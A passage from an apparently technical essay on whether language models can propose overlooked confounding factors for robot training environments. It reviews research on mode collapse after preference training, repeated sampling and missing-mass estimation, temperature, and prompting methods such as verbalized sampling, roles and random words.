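Here $s$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the base model (the model before preference training) gives to the answer, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

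$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big).$$

KL measures how far apart the two models are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is already known to be proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Substituting the biased reward turns $e^{\alpha\log\pi_0/\beta}$ into $\pi_0^{\alpha/\beta}$, while the noise cancels because it is the same for every answer. The result is

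$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\gamma$ stands for $1+\alpha/\beta$.

If raters have any taste for the familiar, $\gamma$ is greater than 1. When several answers are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them, and only the power remains. Suppose the base model names one of three equally useful factors for the box-carrying robot, and let $\gamma=2$, which means that $\alpha=\beta$:

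| Factor | Base model | Squared | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Floor texture | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Compression pattern | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last column shows each square divided by the sum of the squares, 0.46. The factors stay in the same order, but the compression pattern now comes up about once in 46 answers instead of once in ten.

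Higher quality can make up for unfamiliarity, but the difference has to be large. The tuned model names the compression pattern as often as lighting only if the pattern's true reward is higher by $\gamma\beta\ln 6$, which is about $1.8\beta$ with unbiased raters and $3.6\beta$ when $\gamma=2$. A rater who has never heard of compression as a confound may not notice the extra quality.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% or 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in about 52–62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker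 because the pairs weren't matched for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets.

The raters' bias therefore looks real, but its effect on lists of factors is uncertain for two reasons. The HelpSteer estimates of $\alpha$, 0.57 and 0.65, are for typicality per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so dividing them by $\beta$ does not give $\gamma$. The value of 2 in the table is only an illustration. More importantly, the test measured how familiar the text was, and an answer can describe an unusual factor in ordinary words. Nobody has tested whether raters would give such an answer a lower score.

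Other stages of training also narrow a model's answers, not just preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The figures below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

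| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came when the models learned to imitate example answers, a stage in which raters don't compare answers. The Think version learned from examples written by only two other models. Those two may have passed on the effects of their own training, so raters' tastes could still have played an indirect part, but typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers, which aren't worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions but only 38% on a coding test.

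### Factors that people cannot see or name

For some factors, $w_f$ is close to zero because people don't notice what causes the failures. Some well-documented examples involve cameras. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use. They trained a simple classifier to guess from those numbers how the picture had been processed. With the best encoders, its guesses among six levels of JPEG compression were right more than 80% of the time, although people often can't see such differences.

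These traces can also outweigh the content of the picture. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then asked each encoder to match each photograph to its counterpart from the other camera. An encoder that was almost always right could fall below 85% when all the wrong options came from the same type of camera as the query. A robot that uses such an encoder could learn the compression pattern around the dock without anyone noticing that pattern in the video.

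Encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive, and those trained with heavy random changes to colour and geometry were the least. When Ramos and colleagues added such changes to the training of a CLIP-type model, it kept less information about the camera and processing. This adds to the evidence that varying some factors can weaken a system's reliance on others.

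People can't see these traces, but they have names for them. Many engineering texts discuss JPEG compression, so a language model might well list it. Other patterns have no name. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that image classifiers rely on "non-robust features", faint patterns that help to predict the right label but look like noise to people. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the central experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They altered each training picture until a trained network responded to it as it did to a different picture, then gave it that other picture's label. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to people, but a new network trained on it did well on ordinary pictures, so it must have learned something predictive that people don't perceive.

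Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they should be called features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the tiny changes used to fool classifiers sometimes contain shapes that people can recognise, so some of what looks like noise may be recognisable on closer inspection. Crawford and colleagues accept that the patterns exist but show that some successful attacks instead exploit a quirk of one particular network. When they designed attacks to fool one network but not others trained in the same way, random flips, crops and colour changes restored the right answer about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks kept their false label 95% of the time.

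Only the predictive patterns are confounds, because they are properties of the data, while a quirk is a property of one network. Neither a person nor a language model could list these patterns. But a proposer could still suggest a class that contains them, such as "small changes to any pixel", and a designer could vary the whole class without knowing what is in it. A factor that has no name is therefore harder to propose, but not impossible.

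### Research ideas from the same papers

If models favour common ideas, the preference should show when models and people work from the same material. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared human and model ideas using 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine other models each proposed an idea after receiving only the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. GPT-5.4-mini then classified every human and model idea by the reason for doing the research and the kind of method, with seven categories for each. On a test set, its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

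To measure how evenly the ideas were spread, the researchers used normalized entropy,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{c} P(c)\log_2 P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of ideas in category $c$. It is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into the same one. Raising 7 to the power $H$ converts it into an equivalent number of equally common categories.

| | Human entropy | Model entropy | Equivalent categories, human | Equivalent categories, models |
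|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the research | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Kind of method | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

Bridging separate lines of work was the reason for 12.1% of human ideas but 47–64% of the models' ideas. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised this share in both cases tested, from 50% to 71% with Qwen3-8B. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers didn't lower it.

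A closer analysis of two of the models showed that their ideas clustered around popular technical topics. People were about ten times as likely as these models to propose replacing a specific component or decoupling two things that had become entangled. Designers remove a confound by decoupling the factors involved, so the rarity of such proposals from the models is a bad sign, although these were ideas for papers, not for training environments.

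The comparison is harder on the models than it looks, because the human ideas come from thousands of research teams while each row of model results comes from a single model. A single laboratory asked for 11,683 ideas would also repeat itself. A designer wants to know how a model compares with one person, but the study compares it with a whole profession. The task also encouraged bridging, since it gave the model a few papers and told it to look for gaps across them, although Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other prompts. The categories describe types of idea, so a model could use only three types and still name a wide range of factors.

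### Models can also be too varied

Narrow answers are not an unavoidable property of language models. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, $C(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)^2$. They divided the model's figure by that of the people it was meant to imitate:

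$$R=\frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}.$$

The model repeats itself too much if the ratio $R$ is above 1 and is too varied if $R$ is below 1. In the example with three factors, preference training raises the chance of a match from 0.46 to 0.65, so $R$ would be 1.4 if the base model's answers were as varied as people's.

The researchers compared four small models with human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were clearly too narrow, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. For computer programs, which were compared by similarity of structure instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models too narrow and two too varied. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides, and on the surveys about 3,000 examples were enough to keep them within 10% of it. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make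 a model narrower. One model started close to 1 on the surveys, but a little fine-tuning pushed it up to 2.22 on one of them before more data brought it back.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching can't be larger than the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's:

$$|C(\text{people})-C(\text{model})|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})}.$$

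A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore become about as varied as they are.

This is good evidence that mode collapse isn't inevitable, but it is less useful for finding missing factors. Nobody has thousands of independent lists of what to vary in the same simulator. Even with such data, a model that reached $R=1$ would have learned to name each factor about as often as designers do. It would no longer propose lighting too often, but it would keep the designers' blind spots. A model whose proposals are too varied doesn't necessarily have good coverage either. The human programs in the comparison had all passed their tests, but the models' programs only had to be readable as code, so some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes.

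### What wide reading adds

A model that prefers much-discussed factors could still name many that a particular designer would miss, because different fields discuss different things. Dermatology researchers know about the rulers, medical statisticians know that people who take their pills differ from those who don't, and specialists in fake images know about JPEG compression. A large language model has probably read about all of these, but a warehouse engineer may not know about any of them. Even if the model names only the most famous confound in each field, most of those will be new to the engineer.

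The citation study gives some support for this. Liu and colleagues mapped co-authorships and found that human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7–10% of cases, compared with 0.5–1.6% for the models. But the researchers could trace such connections for only about a quarter of the human citations and fewer of most models' citations, and all the papers being completed were about language processing. The result therefore shows that models cite work beyond that of an author's colleagues, but it doesn't show that they bring in ideas from distant fields.

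Whether a model draws on its broad training data also depends on the prompt. In the formula for preference training, every probability is conditional on the prompt $x$. If the prompt describes a warehouse robot, the most likely answers are those common in text about robots. A confound from dermatology becomes likely only if the model detects the resemblance between a ruler beside a lesion and a marking beside a dock. The security study suggests that giving the model outside documents can help.

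## Does drawing more samples widen the list?

In the example of preference training, the tuned model named the compression pattern about once in 46 answers. A designer who asks once will probably miss it, but one who asks 100 times has an 89% chance of seeing it. Repeated sampling therefore seems like an easy way to recover factors that training made rare, though how much it recovers depends on how rare they are.

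### How the list grows with each draw

Suppose that each draw is a separate call to the model with the same prompt, and that a draw names factor $i$ with probability $p_i$. One draw misses the factor with probability $1-p_i$, so $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. Adding up each factor's chance of appearing at least once gives the expected number of distinct factors:

$$E[D_n]=\sum_i \big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big).$$

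The table shows the chance that a single factor has appeared.

| Probability per draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

It takes about $0.7/p_i$ draws to have an even chance of seeing factor $i$, which is 700 draws for the middle row and 700,000 for the last. Later draws also add fewer new factors on average, because draw $n+1$ adds an average of $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$ and every term in that sum shrinks as $n$ grows.

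### Estimating what is left to draw

Nobody knows the $p_i$ in advance, but a designer can estimate how much a model still has to offer. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked out how at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. If each draw names one factor, and $f_1$ is the number of factors that have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

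$$\hat{M}=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The Good-Turing method estimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next draw names a factor not yet seen. If 12 factors have turned up exactly once in 1,000 draws, that chance is about 1.2%.

Factor $i$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Summing over factors and dividing by $n$ gives the estimate's average value, $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is also the average missing mass after $n-1$ draws. The estimate's bias is therefore only the amount by which one more draw reduces the average missing mass, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias falls as $1/n$. The relative error can still be large when very little missing mass remains, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator avoids this for every possible distribution.

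The estimate describes only the proposer's own distribution. In the imaginary warehouse B, the model named 9 of the 40 factors that mattered. Suppose it gives the other 31 practically no probability. After 1,000 draws, each of the nine has appeared many times and none exactly once, so the estimated chance of drawing a new factor is zero. That is correct, because more draws would add practically nothing, but 31 factors are still missing. The estimate would also be zero in warehouse A, where no factors are missing.

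Missing mass is the probability that the next sample names a new factor, not the number of factors left to find. A 1% chance of something new could come from ten factors with a probability of 0.001 each or from 10,000 with a probability of one in a million each, and many of those could be useless. A designer can still use the estimate to decide when to stop drawing samples.

### Four thousand research ideas

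In the best-known measurement of repetition, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. Only about 200 per topic were not duplicates, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off. The prompts should have prevented much of this repetition, since each one included ten randomly chosen papers and the titles of earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

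Expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the model's best ideas as more novel than ideas by 49 human researchers. So a model that constantly repeats ideas can still produce some that are new to a designer.

The figure of 200 depends on what counts as a duplicate. Si and colleagues used a program to turn each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, a threshold they set after inspecting examples. A lower threshold would have left fewer ideas.

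The count is sensitive because later ideas face thousands of comparisons. Imagine 4,000 ideas that are all different, and let $q$ be the chance that any two of them cross the threshold by accident. If these accidents are independent, the expected number of survivors is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3999}(1-q)^k=\frac{1-(1-q)^{4000}}{q}.$$

With $q=0.005$ this comes to 200. So one false match in every 200 pairs could produce the published figure even if the model never repeated itself. Inspection by hand makes such an extreme case unlikely. But a program is likely to match different ideas that share a topic and a template, and if half of the matches were false, the same calculation would put the true number closer to 400. The model does repeat ideas, but the exact number is unreliable.

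A loose threshold for treating two factors as the same could do harm. A program might merge "vary the brightness of the lamps" with "vary the angle of the sunlight" and lose the second, which the robot that failed on a winter afternoon needed in its training.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count with a newer model. In the closest later study, *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each of many open-ended requests from 18 open models. They used a trained classifier to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, and it agreed with human judgements on 79% of pairs in one test and 88% in another. The table gives averages for a model picked at random for each request.

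| Way of asking | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two answers per call | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All answers in one list | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Asking for a list doubled the number of distinct answers, presumably because the model could take its earlier answers into account. The answers also became shorter, and those further down a list were worse. A small model with one billion parameters gave the most complete sets of answers to these requests. It averaged 42.6 distinct answers, but their average quality was only about 3.

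Some questions had a fixed set of correct answers that anyone could look up, such as the countries of North America. On these, GPT-4o gave 89.8% of the correct answers within 50 attempts, 92.8% within 100 and 94.1% within 1,000. The last 900 attempts added 1.3 percentage points, and about 6% of the answers were still missing.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature $T$, the probability $p_i$ becomes

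$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Values above 1 flatten the distribution. In the preference-training example, training had squared the base model's probabilities, so a temperature of 2 takes the square root and brings the compression pattern back from one answer in 46 to one in ten. But if $p_i$ is larger than $p_j$, then $p_i^{1/T}$ is larger than $p_j^{1/T}$ at every temperature. Lighting therefore stays ahead of the compression pattern however high the setting. (This holds exactly for single tokens. Longer answers can occasionally change places, because the model rescales its probabilities at every step.)

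Flattening also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose a model answers "lighting" with probability 0.95 and gives each of 50,000 other answers a probability of one in a million. One of those answers is the hum of the dock's motor, and the rest are nonsense. At a temperature of 2, the motor's hum becomes about 20 times as likely, or one answer in 51,000, but 98% of answers are nonsense.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a study of 14 real models. The researchers took a partly written answer, tried thousands of possible next tokens, let the model finish each version, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the model's ranking. Common sampling methods discard everything below some rank or probability, so they either lose good continuations or let in bad ones. Larger models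 were only slightly better.

The losses multiply over the length of an answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective share of valid answers that a model uses. If token probabilities fall geometrically with rank, and $m$ is the number of points where an answer could validly continue in more than one way, then

$$\text{diversity}\le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of invalid answers that the designer tolerates and $c(\epsilon)$ approaches $\ln 2$ as that share approaches zero. A designer who tolerates almost no nonsense thus loses at least half of the variety at each such point. Ten points leave about a thousandth.

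The ranking is sometimes sound. When asked to name a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B ranked valid continuations above all others, and only its probabilities were too uneven. But the states are a short, well-known list, and overlooked confounds are more likely to be ranked low, among nonsensical continuations.

Ordinary increases in temperature add little variety, even on simple tasks. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models a word-association test at temperatures from 0.9 to 1.2, and each model's ten most frequent words still made up about a quarter of its output on average.

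### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who traced mode collapse partly to raters' preference for familiar text, proposed a workaround called verbalized sampling, which needs no access to the model's settings. The prompt asks for several answers at once, typically five, each with a probability. It can also ask for answers with probabilities below, say, 10%, which steers the model towards less typical ones. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, so asking for one factor produces a typical factor, while asking for a set of factors with probabilities produces a spread closer to what the base model learned.

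In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on poems at successive stages of training of Tulu, an open model, measuring diversity as one minus the average similarity between answers. The base model scored 45.4%. After preference training, direct requests scored 10.8%, while verbalized sampling scored about two thirds as high as the base model.

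Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. People rated how different pairs of outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4:

| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list was almost as good as verbalized sampling, which also asks for the probability of each answer. Results conflict on factual questions with many correct answers, which are closer to listing factors. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling covered more of the answers than a plain list on average across models. Liu and colleagues found no consistent advantage. Adding probabilities to their list prompt raised coverage after 100 answers from 92.4% to 93.8% for Llama 8B but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. Asking for many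 answers together is clearly worthwhile, and asking for probabilities as well takes little enough extra effort to be worth trying.

A more basic limit is that restoring the frequencies of the training text also restores its reporting bias. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the averages closely matched how often each state appears in a large public collection of training text. That is a good result if the goal is to recover the base model's distribution. But in the earlier sketch of reporting bias, a method that did this perfectly would reproduce the 400-to-1 ratio of texts about lighting to texts about motor sounds, even though lighting caused only twice as many failures.

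### Distributions that a model can describe but not sample

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) help explain why asking a model for a list works better than repeatedly asking it for a single answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

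They measured error by total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when two distributions have nothing in common. Over five tasks of this kind, the average error was 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for descriptions.

Repeated calls covered the options just as poorly. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, and 200 calls produced only 15 different numbers. If all the numbers had been equally likely, the formula for distinct factors gives $100\,(1-0.99^{200})\approx 87$ different numbers. With 42 forbidden, the model chose 37 in 52% of calls. A designer who tells a model to leave out lighting may similarly get floor texture over and over.

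Newer models differ in how much their answers vary across repeated calls. GPT-5.4 produced 59 different numbers in 200 calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the number 47 every time. All five additional models that Jang and colleagues tested could accurately reproduce a target distribution in one call by writing a list of 20 answers in the right proportions.

On the 70/30 task, GPT-4o's log-probabilities for A and B differed by 14.75, which is too wide a gap for temperature to close. Producing the right split would require a temperature of about 17 (14.75 divided by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$), but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

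For these descriptions, the model only had to repeat a target stated in the prompt, so opinion surveys are a fairer test. For 100 survey questions, Jang and colleagues compared one call that described the public's answers with 100 calls that each imitated a respondent. The error was 0.22 for the description and 0.46 for the imitations, so describing was better but still far from accurate. Because the surveys supplied the possible answers, this is evidence about choosing answers rather than listing them. The doubling that Liu and colleagues found when they asked for all answers together is better evidence about listing.

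When GPT-4o wrote ten lists of 20 answers for the same task, the items came in nearly the same order each time. Asking for the same list again may therefore add few new answers, and Good–Turing estimates don't apply directly to the entries because they aren't independent draws.

Rewording the question helped more. Jang and colleagues asked four open models five open-ended survey questions, paraphrasing each question differently from call to call. This raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, which is equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording can spread answers more evenly but cannot "add options the prior excludes".

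### Rare factors and factors with almost no probability

Repeated sampling works well for finding factors that rarely appear in a model's answers. If one answer in 1,000 includes the compression pattern, 3,000 draws have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A program can collect the answers and merge obvious repeats, leaving a list that an engineer can read in an afternoon.

An item with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw needs three million draws for the same chance of appearing at least once. A language model gives some probability to every string of text, so in principle enough draws would include the hum of the dock's motor, as would enough random typing. Someone would still have to pick it out from the nonsense. Language models were poor at this in 2024. In the heart-trial study, a model's "yes" multiplied the odds that a variable was a real confounder by 1.3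 at most. When Si and colleagues tested models as judges of research ideas, the best one agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. Later models probably judge better. But if one candidate in 50,000 is real and a judge's "yes" multiplies the odds by 100, someone would still have to check about 500 approved candidates for each real one.

Since the probabilities depend on the prompt, a factor with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in an answer about warehouse robots might have a one-in-1,000 chance in an answer about microphones. Ten thousand draws from the first prompt would find it about 1% of the time, but moving half of them to the second would find it more than 99% of the time. Xu and Zhang (2026) found a related effect in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. When they had models think in different languages,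 pooling the answers raised the limit on the variety that sampling could reach. But someone has to choose the second prompt, and an engineer who has never thought about sound has no reason to ask about microphones. If none of the designers' prompts gives a factor a usable probability, drawing more samples will not put it on the list.

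## Do adversarial prompts and outside stimuli widen the list?

A different prompt might recover a factor that more samples from the same prompt would miss, but the engineer has to choose it without knowing which factor is missing. Four kinds of prompt are meant to move a model away from its usual answers without suggesting specific new ones. The table applies them to the box-carrying robot, using invented prompts and answers.

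| Kind of prompt | What the engineer asks | What the model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what experts overlook | "What do robotics experts usually forget to vary?" | motor delay, reflections on the floor |
| Show the list so far | "Here are 30 factors. Name ten that are not among them." | wall colour, shadows, labels on the boxes |
| Assign a role or tell a failure story | "You tune pianos for a living. What would you notice at this dock?" | the hum of the dock's motor |
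| Supply outside material | "List the properties of a beehive and match each to something in the warehouse." | the hum, repeating patterns on the marking |

The piano tuner and the beehive are lucky picks. Most roles and words would add nothing useful.

### Asking what experts overlook

A model asked what experts overlook will tend to name factors that people have described as overlooked. The word "overlooked" steers the model towards complaints that designers neglect a factor, and whoever wrote such a complaint had already noticed the factor. If researchers have described motor delay as neglected in 200 papers and never mentioned the hum of a dock, the model will probably answer "motor delay", which is new only to a team that hasn't read those papers.

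Nobody seems to have measured whether asking a model for overlooked training factors widens its list, but a similar request backfired with product ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) had a model revise 100 ideas for student products twice, making each one bolder each time. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. The bolder ideas scored 0.575, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4o's ordinary ideas and 0.773 for people's. Many of the revised products had an added scent. The model apparently relied on a stereotype of boldness, and a request for overlooked factors could also produce stereotyped answers.

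### Showing the model its earlier answers

Experiments have had mixed results on whether letting a model see its earlier proposals makes new ones more varied. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave two models a catalogue of 273 concepts from papers on language models and asked for novel but feasible combinations of three. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the equivalent of 56.5 completely different combinations in 300 separate calls, and 197.9 when it wrote all 300 in one call. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure rose from 97.4 to 182.7.

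*MetaMuse* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from DrEureka's) found almost no benefit when models had to invent designs. The models had to design rules for what a cache, which keeps some data close at hand, should discard when it fills up. Textbooks describe several, such as discarding whatever has gone unused for longest. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Llama3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 for new rules, had GPT-4o turn each into code, and ran the code on 30 synthetic workloads. They then matched each of 1,200 designs to the textbook rule it most resembled in performance.

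The designs clustered around a few of the best-known rules. Every design had to be placed in some group, so the evidence of bias is how much the groups differed in size. Adding all earlier designs to the prompt barely changed this. In a later comparison, the standard deviation of the groups' shares fell from 0.14 to 0.11 with GPT-4o and stayed at 0.11 with the other two models.

The catalogue may explain the disagreement. Claude could move on to unused concepts because somebody else had already listed them. The models designing caches had no such list, and a design with a new description often behaved like an old one. Asking for more training factors is closer to the cache task.

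The instructions also affect how varied a model's ideas are. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o propose ten fitness products one at a time with its earlier ideas in view. They labeled each idea by its area of fitness, the need it served and the form of the product. Each further idea added about 1.02 new labels, the same rate as for people. The rate rose to 1.35 when the model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be more distinct, and then wrote out the ideas. People who followed a similar procedure hardly improved. An engineer could likewise ask the model to list factors by name, replace the near-repeats, and then explain each one.

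### Roles and failure stories

Revising a list does little to change where the model starts, but giving it a role can. Deng and colleagues compared 99 people with 99 GPT-4o sessions for each kind of prompt. Each person or session produced ten ideas, and the researchers counted the different combinations of the three labels.

| Who produced the ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a role | 89 |
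| GPT-4o as well-known fitness innovators | 164 |
| GPT-4o as randomly chosen ordinary people | 208 |
| People | 208 |

The ordinary roles came from a public collection and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Deng and colleagues suggest that these roles worked better than famous innovators because texts often mention famous innovators together, so their names lead a model to similar ideas. Using ordinary roles and revising titles together worked best, producing 240 combinations from 83 sessions, compared with 196 from 83 people.

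Newer models may need this help more. In groups of ten sessions without roles, GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered 4.22 labels on average, compared with 8.71 for GPT-4o's and 14.29 for people's.

Random roles are useful to a designer because nobody has to know in advance that sound matters. But the researchers derived the labels from the ideas themselves, so the counts can't show what people and models both missed. The study also didn't test failure stories, such as asking why the robot drove to the wrong side of the building. Such a story might draw on accident reports, as a role draws on a profession.

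Terwiesch and colleagues also found that random roles brought GPT-4o close to human diversity, at 0.757. More eccentric roles did not steadily increase diversity. They moved the ideas further from the human ones, but the ideas still clustered. A designer might welcome such a cluster, since even a narrow set of proposals can fill gaps in their list if it covers ideas people seldom consider.

### Random words, worked through in fixed steps

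When Terwiesch and colleagues put random Shakespeare sonnets into the prompt, diversity hardly rose, from 0.679 to 0.686. A model can easily ignore a sonnet. MetaMuse also uses unrelated material, but makes the model work through it:

1. A program draws four words at random from 2,899 common English words.
2. The model lists properties of each. "Flower" might give "a ring of petals".
3. It connects those properties to caches. The ring might suggest a circular buffer, a store that wraps round to its beginning when it reaches the end.
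4. It combines these observations into a design.
5. It writes the code.

Without the intermediate steps, models sometimes did little more than use the words as variable names. With GPT-4o, the steps raised the number of distinct designs from 149 to 175.

Adding random words to a prompt turns it into many different prompts. Suppose the plain prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the dock's hum, but the chance is one in ten if the prompt contains any of five words, such as "bee" or "purr". Four randomly drawn words include at least one of those five about 0.7% of the time, so the hum appears in roughly one answer in 1,450. It then takes about 1,000 answers, instead of 700,000, to have an even chance of seeing the hum. This gain depends on the assumption that some common words make the hum much more likely to appear.

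Ma and colleagues had each method produce 350 designs and counted how many performed differently from one another. For caches, MetaMuse produced 1.47 to 1.78 times as many distinct designs as the model-based baselines on average, depending on the model. For packing items into as few bins as possible, it produced 1.31 to 1.80 times as many.

A slightly worse copy of an old rule would also count as distinct, so it helps to check how good the best designs are. With GPT-4o, MetaMuse's best cache design had a miss rate 5–10% lower than the baselines' best designs at the 90th-percentile workload. The design counted how many times the cache had kept each item while discarding another, an idea the company's engineers had not found obvious.

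### Measuring difference by behaviour

MetaMuse compares performance because wording is a poor guide to whether two designs differ. GPT-4o once proposed discarding the item with the fewest uses, and another time proposed discarding the item with the lowest priority, where each use raised the priority. These are the same rule. If $p_j(c)$ is the performance of design $c$ on workload $j$, the difference between two designs is

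$$d(c,c')=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{30}\big(p_j(c)-p_j(c')\big)^2},$$

which is zero for the two descriptions of that rule.

One version of MetaMuse also uses these distances to choose words. It finds the point in performance space farthest from every design so far, draws two random sets of words, and keeps the set that a statistical model predicts will produce a design closer to that point. With this method, the count rose from 175 to 197 for GPT-4o but fell from 144 to 140 for DeepSeek-V3.

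The equivalent for training factors would be to change one at a time and record how the trained robot's behaviour changes across a set of test scenes. Brighter lamps and a longer camera exposure might have nearly the same effect and count as one factor. Low sunlight might send the robot somewhere else and count as a separate factor, even if a program that compares wording would group it with brighter lamps.

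Success rates alone would not show which cue misled a robot. A robot misled by a hum and one misled by a compression pattern might fail equally often, so the record should also include where each one went. The way the cue is changed matters too. Switching off the hum might have no effect if the robot can also see the dock, while playing a similar hum across the building might lead it away.

### Searching for ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

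MetaMuse draws its words blindly, whereas Artiles and colleagues tried to calculate which ideas are sensible but unlikely to occur to anyone in a field. They extracted 273 concepts from 16,068 papers and trained two small models on them.

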